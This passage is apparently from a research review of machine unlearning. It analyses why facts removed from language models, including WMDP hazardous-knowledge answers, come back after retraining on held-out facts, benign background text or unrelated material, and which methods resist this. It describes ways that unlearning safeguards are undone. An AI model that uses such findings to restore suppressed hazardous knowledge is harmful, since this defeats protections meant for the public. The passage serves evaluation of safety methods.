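Deliberate unlearning targets the forget set, unlike random noise or uniform shrinking. It could push all the unwanted answers in the same direction, for example toward a refusal. Relearning a few facts could then undo much of the change for all the answers.

This example is a constructed illustration, not a published result. A linear memory has keys of length 1 and stores two facts whose keys have overlap *c*. A fact's loss is the output the memory used to give for it minus the output it gives now. Relearning the first fact adds its full loss back to the output at its own key, and adds *c* times that loss to the output at the second key. If a developer suppressed the facts by subtracting the same vector from both outputs, the second fact regains a share *c* of what it lost.

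With more facts, these benefits add up. Suppose that the developer has equally suppressed 100 facts, every pair of keys has an overlap of 0.1, and a tester relearns 50 of them completely. Each relearned fact also benefits from corrections to the other 49, so it needs a correction of its own of only 1/(1 + 49 × 0.1), or about 0.17 of its loss. Fifty such corrections reach each of the remaining facts at a tenth of their strength, so the share of lost output that returns is

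(50 × 0.1)/(1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 0.85

Facts that the tester never retrained recover about 85% of their lost output. If the keys do not overlap, these facts recover none of it, no matter how many others the tester retrains.

The table compares the three kinds of forgetting in this memory. Each figure is the average squared error on the facts that the tester did not relearn, as a percentage of the error before relearning. The row for shrinking assumes that the answers are unrelated.

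| Cause of forgetting | Two facts, overlap 0.6, one relearned | 100 facts, overlap 0.1, 50 relearned | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the weights | 64% | 92% | 100% |
| Shrinking all the weights | 136% | 101% | 100% |
| Equal suppression | 16% | 2% | 100% |

Noise and shrinking have small effects in the middle column because these keys share only one direction. Random keys in a network near capacity overlap in many directions, which is why Stone and Jupp found much larger effects.

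Interference from new learning can suppress old associations almost equally. When all inputs consist of zeros and ones, a new association overlaps positively with every old one, and learning it in a linear memory shifts all their outputs the same way. This may partly explain why recovery was so strong in Hinton and Plaut's simulation, although their network had a hidden layer.

Exact deletion subtracts the weight update that stored each fact, so each fact loses its own answer instead of a common output. Relearning that the Space Needle is in Seattle then adds a weak "Seattle" signal to the output for every key that overlaps the Space Needle's, but it restores none of the other deleted answers.

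### A test of shared suppression

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) propose in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* that current unlearning methods do create a shared mechanism of this kind, which the paper calls an inhibitor. Relearning part of the forget set would then switch off the inhibitor for the whole set. The researchers tested the idea on small models before moving on to language models.

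In one test, Qian and colleagues trained a linear classifier with 145 weights to separate clusters of points on a plane from a uniform background. They then made it unlearn two sets of clusters, A and B, by training it to label them as background. This reduced accuracy on A from 100% to 2%, but retraining on B alone raised it to 93%. Recovery was much weaker when they placed the clusters so that the two sets overlapped less.

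They next unlearned the same sets in stages, first A alone while training the classifier to keep B, then both together. Retraining on B now raised accuracy on A to only 30%. The protection worked in only one direction, because retraining on A still raised accuracy on B to 96%. Accuracy after unlearning was almost the same for both methods, so the difference could not be predicted from it.

This is good evidence that recovery depends on how the developer made the classifier forget, since the retraining data were the same in both cases. It is weaker evidence that the classifier still held information about A. A and B had the same correct label, so a classifier that had never learned A might also have given that label to nearby points after training on B. During the same retraining, accuracy on a combined test of retained clusters and background fell from 96% to 80%, which suggests that the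 classifier had begun to label too much of the plane as clusters. Retraining a classifier that had never seen A would help distinguish recovery from generalisation.

The linear memory also does not fully explain why unlearning in stages helps. When a tester relearns B in such a memory, the change at A's keys depends only on the key overlaps and the current errors on B, regardless of the order in which the developer unlearned the sets. Unlearning A first may have pushed A's scores further below the classifier's threshold, so that the same correction no longer brought them back above it. Accuracy may not show this difference, because it counts an answer as wrong however far its score is below the threshold.

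Qian and colleagues found a similar pattern in a one-layer transformer that learned which of three symbols tends to follow which. After they unlearned the rules for two of the symbols, accuracy on each fell from 0.91 to about 0.33. Retraining on the second raised accuracy on the first to 0.76, or to 0.51 if they had unlearned the rules in stages. A simpler model without the attention layer showed little or no such recovery. Qian and colleagues do not fully explain this difference, but it fits the idea that recovery requires the two rules to share weights.

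The unlearning method also affects how well a language model resists relearning in general. In *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026), a model scored 5.21 on a measure of hazardous knowledge before unlearning. Gradient ascent reduced the score to 1.53, and relearning raised it to 4.88. NPO reduced it to 0.98, and relearning raised it to 5.01. Subtracting a weight difference made the model more resistant to relearning. Without a retrained reference model, however, it is unclear how much of each rise was recovery and how much was new learning.

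### How far the theorems reach

Stone and Jupp proved their theorems for linear networks and warn that some nonlinear networks may behave differently. A transformer responds almost linearly to a small enough change in its weights, so the algebra still applies approximately, with the gradient of a fact's output in place of its key. The overlap between two facts' gradients then determines how much relearning one fact alters the other. The approximation may fail if unlearning or relearning moves the weights far enough to change the gradients, and no theorem establishes how far that is for a large language model.

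The theorems also assume that the network has at least as many weights per output as associations, and that the noise is independent of the stored content. Unlearning violates the second assumption by design, so the theorems do not predict the share *n*₂/*n* for an unlearned model.

Even in a linear network, relearning some associations can fail to recover others that are still stored in the weights, so this failure is not evidence of removal. For example, shrinking all the weights leaves every association recoverable by rescaling, but relearning some of them would usually make the others worse. A tester could then wrongly conclude that the others were gone. Equally suppressed facts whose keys do not overlap would also show no recovery, although their answers remain in the weights.

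## Unlearned language models tested on facts not shown in retraining

A tester can retrain a language model on some of the facts a developer made it forget and see whether the others come back, although the free-lunch theorems do not cover such a model. Deeb and Roger ran this test on several common unlearning methods in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). Most of the unlearned knowledge from pretraining, the model's initial training on a very large body of text, came back.

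They count a fact as removed only if the weights reveal nothing about it. Suppose a method has removed the founding year of the World Health Organization, 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the unlearned weights would then have been the same, apart from random variation in training. In symbols,

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *Y* is the answer, θ stands for the trained weights, *U* is the unlearning procedure, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it from accuracy after retraining. High accuracy on facts left out of the retraining shows that the weights still hold information about them. Low accuracy is weaker evidence, because a different attack might have worked.

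### Retraining on four fifths of the facts

The test needs facts that cannot be guessed from one another, such as that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that Pac-Man came out in 1980. The developer first tries to remove all of these facts from the model by unlearning. The tester then retrains the model on four fifths of them and measures its accuracy on the remaining fifth.

Deeb and Roger used four sets of questions, each with four possible answers:

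- Years asks when major events of the 20th century happened.
- MMLU is a general exam with 58 subject sets, which they grouped into ten categories that share little information. They retrained on four categories, tested on one, and used the other five as the retain set.
- WMDP-Deduped contains 785 of the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. They discarded questions that test skills and any that resembled another question.
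- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random birth years. No model could already know these, so they first taught them by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset.

Each run used 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient difference (gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on the retain set), and training on all the wrong answers to each question. The unlearning data was plain sentences, while the retraining and test data were multiple-choice questions, because a method should remove a fact in whatever form it appears. They set the strength of each method so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on the retain set.

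The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Retraining the original model too controls for anything a model learns about the question format during retraining. The recovery rate was above 88% for every unlearning method on all three sets of facts learned in pretraining.

The 88% recovery rate overstates how much of the information survived, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the answers right by guessing. For example, if the original model scores 75%, a model that had lost the facts would still have a recovery rate of about 33%. An unlearned model that scores 66% has a recovery rate of 88%, but it has regained only 41 of the original model's 50 points above chance, or 82%.

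When Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the Years questions so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the dates. The facts therefore stayed in the weights even when unlearning was not held back to protect other abilities. Deeb and Roger also recovered most of the lost accuracy in a model released by RMU's developers, so a poor implementation of the method cannot explain the result. RepNoise, a defence designed to make harmful fine-tuning harder, also failed once they had tried a wide range of learning rates.

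### Why facts taught by fine-tuning looked easier to remove

The results were different for the invented birthdays. After RMU, retraining again brought most of the birthdays back. But after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the retrained models answered fewer than 35% of the held-out questions correctly. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2% after retraining, slightly above chance, perhaps because this was the best result from several settings.

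In an earlier version of the dataset, some names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the facts after unlearning. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to find the duplicates. After they replaced them, retraining failed to recover most of the facts unlearned with gradient difference or training on wrong answers.

A developer who tested only on invented facts could therefore conclude that gradient difference removes knowledge, even though it left most pretrained knowledge recoverable. Models also learn the facts in TOFU, a widely used benchmark about invented authors, through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger note that they tried only one dataset of this kind, so it is unclear how general the problem is.

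They suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. The linear memory suggests another possible reason. Each error-correcting write depends on earlier ones, and the model learned the birthdays last, so little else depended on them.

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, found that memories from pretraining and fine-tuning also look different inside Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million weights. They trained a linear classifier to recognise, from the model's internal activity, passages it had memorised in pretraining, then fine-tuned the model to memorise a new string. On that string, the classifier scored exactly 50%, no better than chance, at six of the seven depths they examined, and 52% at the other. This is another reason not to generalise from invented facts to pretrained ones, but it does not show which kind is easier to remove.

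### The same steps in 1987

Hinton and Plaut's experiment on relearning part of a forgotten list had almost the same design.

| Step | 1987 experiment | 2024 test |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 100 links between random strings | Real facts from pretraining, or invented birthdays from fine-tuning |
| Forgetting | Training on five new links | Deliberate unlearning of every fact in the set |
| Retraining | 50 or 10 of the original links | 628 facts |
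| Test | Error on the other 50 or 90 links | Accuracy on 157 other facts |
| Reason retraining cannot teach the tested items | The strings are random | The facts do not predict one another |
| Comparison | Error on the retrained links | The original model after the same retraining and, for birthdays, a model that never learned them |

Deeb and Roger do not mention the 1987 experiment or any other relearning research from the 1980s. They present their approach as new and compare it with recent tests of how quickly an unlearned model relearns.

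The experiments differ most in what caused the forgetting. Hinton and Plaut's network forgot as a side effect of learning something else, and the two researchers expected the old links to survive in some form. A developer uses an unlearning method to remove the facts, so it counts against the method if the facts return.

The amount of recovery also suggests how the unlearning worked. If it had acted like random noise in a layer with 4,096 inputs, the free-lunch theorems predict that retraining on 628 facts would remove only about 15% of the squared error on the rest. The comparison is rough because accuracy and squared error are different measures, but an almost complete recovery fits better with a shared suppression that retraining lifts from all the facts at once. Deeb and Roger similarly suggest that retraining removes a general tendency to withhold the unlearned facts.

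### Telling recovery from new learning

A model could also recover a held-out fact by generalising from the facts it is retrained on. The most direct control is to give the same retraining to a model that never learned the facts. For the birthdays, such a model scored 31.2%, which shows that learning some birthdays gives almost no help in predicting the others. Running the same control for facts learned in pretraining would have required training Llama 3 again without them.

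For those facts, the argument depends on using questions that a model can't easily answer from its other knowledge. It would be hard to work out from general knowledge whether Juan Carlos became king in 1971, 1973, 1975 or 1978. Some of the exam questions are weaker tests. One asks how high the resistance should be in part of an electrical meter, which a model might infer from other physics it has learned.

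A tester also needs to know that the retraining test can find hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. They then froze those layers and trained only the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays, so the first half must still have held them. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the test could still miss knowledge if a method suppressed each fact in a different part of the model.

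In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, a paper co-authored by the UK AI Security Institute, Feng, Xu and colleagues criticized unlearning tests more broadly. They showed that some tests add substantial new information to the model, and so may reteach the content instead of recovering it. They also found that results varied greatly between tasks and that many tests relied on spurious correlations. They concluded that current tests can make unlearning look either worse or better than it is.

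Feng and colleagues recommend that testers add as little new information as possible and account for the task on which they measure the model. In their experiments, ignoring either recommendation led to misleading conclusions.

Holding facts out of retraining largely avoids reteaching, because the retraining data do not contain the test answers. Earlier relearning tests drew the retraining data and test questions from the same material, so testers had to retrain on very little or risk reteaching the answers. The held-out design does less to address differences between tasks. Deeb and Roger measured only multiple-choice accuracy, and they note that the method does not suit a skill such as coding, which is hard to divide into independent parts.

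### Eleven methods under one attack

Many published comparisons rank methods by how far they lower a model's score on the forget set. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, tested how such scores change after relearning. They applied eleven methods to the hazardous knowledge in WMDP, then trained each unlearned model on 50 documents from the forget set for five epochs.

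The table shows results for six of the methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Before unlearning, the model scored 70% on the biology questions and 66% on general questions. Guessing would give 25%. NPO derives from DPO, an older preference-based method, and Adaptive RMU is a variant of RMU.

| Method | Biology after unlearning | Biology after relearning | General questions after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obliviate | 70% | 71% | 66% |
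| DPO | 64% | 70% | 64% |
| NPO | 53% | 69% | 63% |
| RMU | 33% | 69% | 65% |
| Adaptive RMU | 27% | 69% | 61% |
| Gradient ascent | 25% | 25% | 27% |

Among the models that still worked, relearning raised scores most where unlearning had lowered them most, mainly because it brought all of them back to about 70%. Relearning also nearly reversed the effect of RMU on another model, Zephyr 7B. Unlearning had cut its average score on biology and cybersecurity from 0.55 to 0.26, and relearning raised it by 0.28.

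After gradient ascent on Llama, relearning did not raise the model's score on hazardous questions. The model could no longer answer general questions either, so this result is weak evidence that the hazardous knowledge was removed. Gradient ascent also reduced Zephyr's general accuracy to about the level of guessing, but relearning raised its score on hazardous questions by 0.17. Much of that gain probably came from the model regaining its ability to answer questions of any kind.

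A gain near zero can also mean that a method did nothing. On Qwen3 32B, most methods left the scores on hazardous questions almost unchanged, so the attack had little to recover.

Ataee and Triantafillou did not test their attack on a model that had never learned the material, so they cannot rule out that their 50 documents taught some of the answers. But such teaching can hardly explain the whole effect. After relearning, the Llama model treated with RMU answered about 465 more of the 1,273 biology questions correctly, far more than 50 documents are likely to cover.

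TRIAGE also measures how unlearning changes a model internally. For each weight θᵢ, it calculates

*F*ᵢ = average of (∂*L*/∂θᵢ)²

where *L* is the loss on a text and the average runs over a set of texts. This shows how sensitive the model's performance on those texts is to that weight. TRIAGE then reports how much the values of *F* change, as a percentage of their original size, for the forget set, for closely related material that the model should keep, and for general text.

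On Llama 3.1 8B, RMU changed these three by 7.1%, 6.0% and 0.2%. DPO changed the related material by 17.8%, more than twice as much as it changed the forget set, although accuracy on related questions fell by only 6.6% of its original value. Key overlap could cause this sort of spread to neighbouring content, which an accuracy test alone would have largely missed.

Models with larger changes on the forget set also tended to regain more, with a rank correlation of 0.65. This may only mean that a method that barely alters a model leaves little to regain. Ataee and Triantafillou warn that a large change does not prove that knowledge was removed, because suppressing or rerouting it would also produce a large change.

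### Relearning speed as evidence

A tester can also measure how quickly a model relearns. In 1885, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described savings in human memory, the time people save when they relearn something they have forgotten. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for savings in speech-recognition models in *Lost but not erased*. Their study imitates the experience of people adopted abroad as children, who may forget their first language completely but later relearn its sounds faster than other learners.

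Researchers trained a model on one language, such as German, for 8,400 updates and then switched it to French. Over the next 4,000 updates, its accuracy at predicting German text from speech fell to 25.9%. This was about the same as its score with scrambled audio (25.4%), so it had effectively stopped recognising German. Its French eventually became as good as that of a model trained only on French.

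When Plantinga and colleagues retrained the model on German, which it had learned before French, it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only model and 12.8% fewer than a model that had learned English before French. The German-first and English-first models had each lost their first language, so the advantage came from earlier exposure to German in particular.

This comparison is close to what a test of overwriting needs, although Plantinga and colleagues were not studying removal. Long training on French had not erased every effect of the German. The similarity between the model's internal activity and that of German-only models stopped declining after about 15,000 updates on French, so further training on French might not have erased the rest. Models that began with English showed some of this similarity too, so part of it was not specific to German.

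The savings were modest. The French-only model needed only about 17% more steps, so most of the relearning was ordinary learning. Without that model for comparison, a tester might have attributed much more of it to memory.

To find where the advantage came from, Plantinga and colleagues swapped groups of layers between the German-to-French and French-only models. The gap in relearning speed was smallest when they swapped the first four of the twelve layers that process the audio. These layers detect basic features of sound, while later ones are better at distinguishing individual speech sounds. The German-to-French model had therefore probably kept a way of analysing sound, not a store of German words. A language model could likewise relearn a subject quickly because it kept useful general features, even if it had lost the particular facts.

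Rupa and Andy measured relearning speed on a much smaller scale. They trained a four-layer transformer with about 810,000 weights to complete a prompt with a secret string, then edited it so that it no longer did. They then trained it on the secret itself and counted the steps until it gave the secret with a probability above 90%. This took one step after edits to the value matrix in the attention layers, two after edits to the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input characters), and three after edits to the feed-forward layers. They conclude that the edits had not removed the secret.

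They may be right, but the step counts do not establish it. The training data contained the secret, and they do not report how many steps a network that had never learned it would need. A return in one to three steps would be strong evidence of a surviving trace if such a network needed a hundred, but no evidence if it also needed one to three. Differences between the edits are even less informative, because the unedited network has a count of two although it already gave the secret with near certainty.

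In a separate test, Rupa and Andy used a network with random weights as a control and trained both networks on background text that never contained the secret. Over 50 steps, the edited network's probability of giving the secret stayed below 0.3%, and the random network's stayed below 1.6%. This result is consistent with either removal or suppression. For relearning on the secret itself, the best control would be a network trained on the same background text without the secret, because a random network would also have to learn the general patterns of the text.

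## Retraining on harmless or unrelated material

A held-out test requires part of the forget set, which most people who fine-tune a released model don't have. They also aren't trying to recover anything, but if training on harmless text can bring forgotten content back, they could do so by accident. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) called this benign relearning in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* and demonstrated it with loosely related public text. Later researchers have sometimes, but not always, produced it with text on entirely different subjects.

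### Background text that omits the answers

Hu and colleagues used several methods to remove hazardous knowledge from Zephyr 7B. They then chose 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on the same subjects, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background. They made sure no paragraph directly answered a test question. After training the unlearned models on these paragraphs, they asked 70 WMDP questions without the multiple-choice options, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. The original model scored 5.92.

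| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After training on background text |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.27 | 6.20 |
| Gradient difference | 1.29 | 6.13 |
| NPO | 1.29 | 4.97 |
| SCRUB | 1.06 | 5.87 |

SCRUB pushes the model's outputs on the forget set away from the original model's, while keeping its other outputs close to them.

Two of the models scored higher than the original, so not all of the gain can be recovered knowledge. Training on clear prose may also have improved how the models answered. Hu and colleagues had no comparison model trained without the hazardous material.

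Their experiment with a novel is harder to explain in this way. They trained Llama 2 7B to memorise an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then made it unlearn the excerpt. They then trained it on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, which contained no text from the excerpt and so could not have taught the model its exact wording. To test recall, they gave the model the first half of fifteen 80-word passages and compared its continuations with the book, scoring shared word sequences from 0 to 1. The score was 0.84 before unlearning, 0.19 after unlearning with gradient ascent, and 0.78 after training on the character facts. When they used NPO for unlearning instead, the score fell to 0.03 and returned to 0.72.

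To study the cause, Hu and colleagues had a model memorise lists of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared a chosen number of times. They made the model unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair, then retrained it on the same lists cut off at "Anthony", so that "Mark" never appeared. After 17 steps of retraining, the model again completed the pair in 100% of tests if the original lists had contained it seven times, 23% if three times, and 0% if once. The last result shows that the shortened lists did not themselves teach "Mark".

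Hu and colleagues conclude that unlearning made each name less likely without removing the link between the names. A linear associative memory may explain why repetition mattered, although they don't draw the comparison. In such a memory, seven writes of the same link add up, so more of the link remains after a given amount is subtracted.

Whether the pair returned also depended on the retraining text. English text ending in "Anthony" restored it in every test, but Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did so in only 9% of tests, no more often than gibberish. Lists of English women's names restored it in 20%.

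### When training on one text improves another

In a linear memory, relearning one fact affects another through the overlap of their keys *k*. Whether it helps also depends on their errors *e*, meaning the right output minus the current output. The benefit to the second fact from a small step on the first is proportional to

(*e*₁·*e*₂)(*k*₁·*k*₂)

If this product is negative, the step does harm. If the model already gives exactly the right output for the harmless text, *e*₁ is zero and training on that text changes nothing.

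Retraining on harmless text can therefore restore a forgotten fact only if the harmless text and the fact share an error, as they do under shared suppression. Overlapping keys are not enough. In the earlier two-fact memory, silencing one key weakened the other fact to 0.64 of its strength. Retraining the weakened fact would repair it, but would not bring back any of the silenced answer if the two answers are unrelated.

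Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, prove a similar condition for larger networks. Let *g*_T be the gradient of the loss on the forgotten content and *g*_S the gradient on the new training text. One step of size η on the new text is certain to reduce the loss on the forgotten content if

*g*_T·*g*_S > (βη/2)‖*g*_S‖²

where β limits how quickly *g*_T can change along the step. With gradients of length 1, β = 10 and η = 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.05. Gradients with an inner product of 0.3 guarantee an improvement, but those with an inner product of 0.02 do not.

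The new text can meet this condition without containing any of the forgotten answers. But the loss may not fall far enough for the model to produce the right answer, and calculating *g*_T requires knowing the forgotten content. A model that never learned the content could also meet the condition if the new text taught it a useful general pattern, so aligned gradients predict a lower loss but not necessarily recovery of the forgotten content.

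### Sentence structure matters more than subject

An earlier benchmark, BLUR, suggested that retraining text restored more of the forgotten content when its subject was closer to that content. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that the sets of text in that comparison differed in size, so models trained on the larger sets received more updates. With the same number of updates for every set, most of the advantage of closely related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even twenty paragraphs of "lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text, restored about as much as text about Harry.

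The paper then compared subject with sentence structure using the invented authors of TOFU. Its researchers made a Llama 2 model forget ten authors and tested whether it could give their full names from details such as their place and date of birth. They tried two kinds of retraining data:

- other questions about the same authors, such as where a named author was born
- requests for the full names of different authors, worded like the test questions

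Similarity was measured by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracting the result from 1. The similarly worded questions had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, and the questions about the same authors averaged 0.23.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on questions about the same authors restored no names, even though the questions contained those names. Retraining on similarly worded questions restored names after a few updates. A retrained reference model scored 0% throughout with either set, so the restored names must have come from information that remained in the unlearned model.

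The researchers also compared the model's internal activity at the last token of each text, and the gradients that each set produced. On both measures, the similarly worded questions were much closer to the test questions. The paper does not discuss associative memories, but one can interpret these measurements in terms of the linear memory, where internal activity corresponds to the key and gradient similarity combines key overlap with shared error.

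The shared error may be in the stock phrasing of the answers. As unlearning continued, the model's error rose faster on repeated phrases such as "The full name of the author is" than on the names. Retraining on similar questions quickly made those phrases likely again, and the names then became likely again too.

If so, varying the wording during unlearning should help. The researchers had GPT-4o paraphrase the forget set, which reduced the set's average similarity to the retraining questions from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrases, retraining restored no names. The model also kept more of its knowledge of the retained authors, with its average score rising from 0.16 to 0.31.

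The successful retraining questions shared the test's wording, but they also asked the model to do the same task of going from birth details to a name. The paraphrasing result suggests that wording matters in its own right, because paraphrases leave the task unchanged. But the model also forgot faster with paraphrases, so after 50 steps it may simply have been further from its original state.

### A network whose knowledge is readable

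Nobody can read a language model's weights to check whether they still contain a particular fact. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) worked with two-layer networks in which this is possible. Each network receives a list of variables that are true or false. It should answer yes if at least one "clause", a group of these variables, has every variable true. One network had 16 variables divided among four clauses. In a trained network, some hidden units have large positive weights from the variables of one clause, so the clause is visible in the weights. Other units keep the network from answering yes when no clause is fully true.

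Kodama and colleagues erased one or two clauses from each network while keeping the others. They used gradient ascent, subtraction of a weight difference (a task vector), and distillation into a new network with random starting weights. They then trained each network on the remaining clauses alone for up to 60 passes. They counted an erased clause as recovered if the network recognised it in at least 80% of the inputs that satisfied it.

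| Erasure method | Cosine distance from the original weights | Recovered, clauses with separate variables | Recovered, clauses sharing variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | up to 0.002 | 46% | 83% |
| Subtracting a task vector | up to 0.017 | 83% | 100% |
| Distillation | about 1 | 0% | 6% |

A cosine distance of 0 means the weights point in the same direction as before, and 1 means they are at right angles to their original direction. Gradient ascent and task vectors had changed the weights so little that the erased clause was still visible in them. The distilled network had developed a different encoding.

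Recovery was more common when clauses shared variables, as expected if it depends on key overlap. Even clauses with separate variables were not completely isolated, because each input had some extra variables switched on and a hidden unit could serve several clauses. Kodama and colleagues suggest that recovery happens through shared features, but they do not describe it in terms of keys.

They considered whether the erasure had been so slight that any small disturbance could undo it, or whether training on the other clauses had pushed the weights back towards their old values. To tell these apart, they took each unit's weights from the variables of a clause and measured what fraction of the movement during retraining lay along the line of the original erasure. For erased clauses after retraining on other clauses, the fraction was between 0.98 and 1.00. Movement in random directions would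 give an average of only about 0.42 for a clause of four variables and 0.29 for one of eight, so the result counts strongly against random drift.

The fraction is weaker evidence that training on the other clauses specifically reversed the erasure. All the variables in a clause play the same role, so training tends to raise or lower their weights together. Either movement would give a fraction near 1, because the measure doesn't depend on whether the weights moved back or further away. The return of the erased clause shows that they moved back far enough to matter.

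The 80% criterion also ignores false alarms, so a network that had become more likely to answer yes to everything could pass it. The distilled networks are evidence against this explanation, since they received the same retraining and almost never passed, although they may have started further from the threshold.

Kodama and colleagues also found large savings. When they retrained on all the clauses, including the erased one, networks treated with gradient ascent recovered it after a median of nine passes. Distilled networks did not reach the threshold within 60 passes, although they could learn the clause in 17 passes from examples of it alone. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the distilled networks' new encoding had little room for an additional clause.

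### Recovery from the retained data

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues found in *From Dormant to Deleted* that training on the retain set can restore forgotten examples almost completely, even though it should be the safest material to train on because a developer already wants the model to know it. They used image classifiers small enough that they could build a retrained reference.

In the main experiment, they trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, then made it unlearn 500 pictures of aeroplanes. They chose unusual pictures because a model retrained without typical ones would still recognise them. After unlearning, accuracy on the forget set was around 50%, close to the retrained model's. Ten passes of training on the retain set alone then raised it to nearly 100% for several methods, including SCRUB. The same training barely changed the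 retrained model's accuracy, so the recovery could not have come from learning from the other aeroplanes.

The effect was similar when the 500 pictures came from all ten classes. It was somewhat weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain set with new pictures from the same source. Training on pictures the network had learned alongside the forgotten ones may move it more directly towards its old solution.

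This result seems to conflict with the linear memory, in which training on a fact has no effect if the output is already exactly right. But classifiers normally train with a loss that rewards greater confidence and never quite reaches zero, so even correctly classified pictures produce some gradient. Unlearning may also have damaged the network's responses to retained pictures in ways that retraining repaired. Siddiqui and colleagues did not measure how well the gradients of the two sets aligned, so their experiment does not test this explanation directly.

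Unlearning methods that left the weights close to the original, in straight-line distance, were generally the easiest to reverse. Many of them also left the network in the same weight-space basin as the original. The retrained model, by contrast, was separated from the original by a high loss barrier, even though both had started from the same random weights.

Siddiqui and colleagues used this finding to design methods that better resist relearning. One adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retain set, while another rewards distance from the original weights. Both resisted relearning much better than existing methods, but the most resistant models had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. A third method created a high loss barrier without moving the weights as far, and it resisted less well, so distance predicted resistance better than the loss barrier did.

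A large change in the weights doesn't by itself show that retraining has removed knowledge. Halving every weight in a Hopfield network moves the weights a long way, but the network can still retrieve every pattern. A small change is a more useful warning, since a network whose weights have barely moved has probably kept much of the knowledge it stored.

The noise method might work because, as in Stone and Jupp's theorem, relearning removes only the noise along directions used by the retraining data. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and the retain set has 49,500 pictures. Even if each picture fixed all ten outputs, the retain set would constrain less than 5% of the directions in weight space. Retraining should then remove little of the noise that disrupts the forgotten pictures. The comparison is rough, because noise this strong may take the network well beyond the range where a linear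 theory applies.

### Unrelated text that restores little

Training on unrelated text does not always restore forgotten knowledge. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, studied variants of RMU whose target is either a random vector or one that represents a concept, such as truthfulness. Fine-tuning the unlearned models on up to 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, but fine-tuning on a few samples from the forget set, or from closely related material, restored it fully.

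Fine-tuning on five samples was sometimes enough to restore most of the accuracy lost to unlearning. Unlearning with a random vector reduced Zephyr 7B's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 63.9% to 26.8%. Fine-tuning on five biology texts raised it to 59.0%, and fine-tuning on five cybersecurity texts raised it to 58.1%. After training on the cybersecurity texts, the model answered about 400 more biology questions correctly, and those texts could not have taught it the answers.

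Dang and colleagues unlearned both subjects together, so this looks like shared suppression. Their method redirected activity on both kinds of text towards the same vector, so reversing the change for one subject would also help restore the other. Wikipedia text would not have the same effect, because the method used similar text as its retain set and trained the model to leave its activity on that text unchanged. This is an interpretation of the results, but Dang and colleagues themselves accept that their methods may mask knowledge instead of erasing it.

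An informal replication, posted on an online forum in 2026, had more success with unrelated material. Its author fine-tuned unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems. The RMU version's accuracy on the biology questions rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original model's 73.2%, while its accuracy on a general exam fell slightly. The NPO version's accuracy on the biology questions rose from 26.8% to 49.3%. For the gradient difference version, accuracy doubled on both the biology questions and the general exam, so much of the biology gain probably came from general improvement, as it did for Zephyr after gradient ascent.

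The mathematics problems, like the test, were questions and answers. That format might explain why retraining on them worked when retraining on Wikipedia text had not, but the two studies also used different models and training settings. Nobody appears to have compared the two kinds of text on the same unlearned model.

The replication also shows why a multiple-choice score can exaggerate recovery. Its author had separately restored some answers by removing a direction from the models' internal activity, without further training. When the models explained these answers in their own words, the author judged only 40% to 47% of the recoveries genuine. In the rest, the explanation contradicted the chosen answer or did not support it. A smaller check after the mathematics training found a similar pattern.

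But even for questions that the unlearned models had answered correctly all along, the author judged only 60% to 63% of the explanations sound. Damage from unlearning therefore caused much of the incoherence. A model may give an unsound explanation without having guessed, or choose the correct answer without having recovered the fact.

Li and colleagues found a related risk for private information. They studied links between people and email addresses that language models had learned and then partly lost during ordinary training on other text. They then trained the models briefly without supplying any genuine private records, and the share of addresses the models produced rose by 6 to 21 percentage points, in one case from 42% to 63%. This study had a better control, a matching model that had never been trained on the links. The same weight changes left that model's share at 13%, so the improvement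 depended on what the first model had learned earlier.

Recovery was much weaker for random pairings, in which a name gives no clue to the answer. This fits the gradient condition, because random pairings have less in common, so training on one should do less to improve another. There was also almost no recovery when Li and colleagues used NPO to unlearn the links. Retraining raised the score from 71.0% to 71.3% after moderate unlearning and left it at 32.0% after stronger unlearning. Hu and colleagues had reversed most of the effect of NPO by training on closely related text, so these links may still be recoverable with different training material.

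## Facts that disappear during fine-tuning and return

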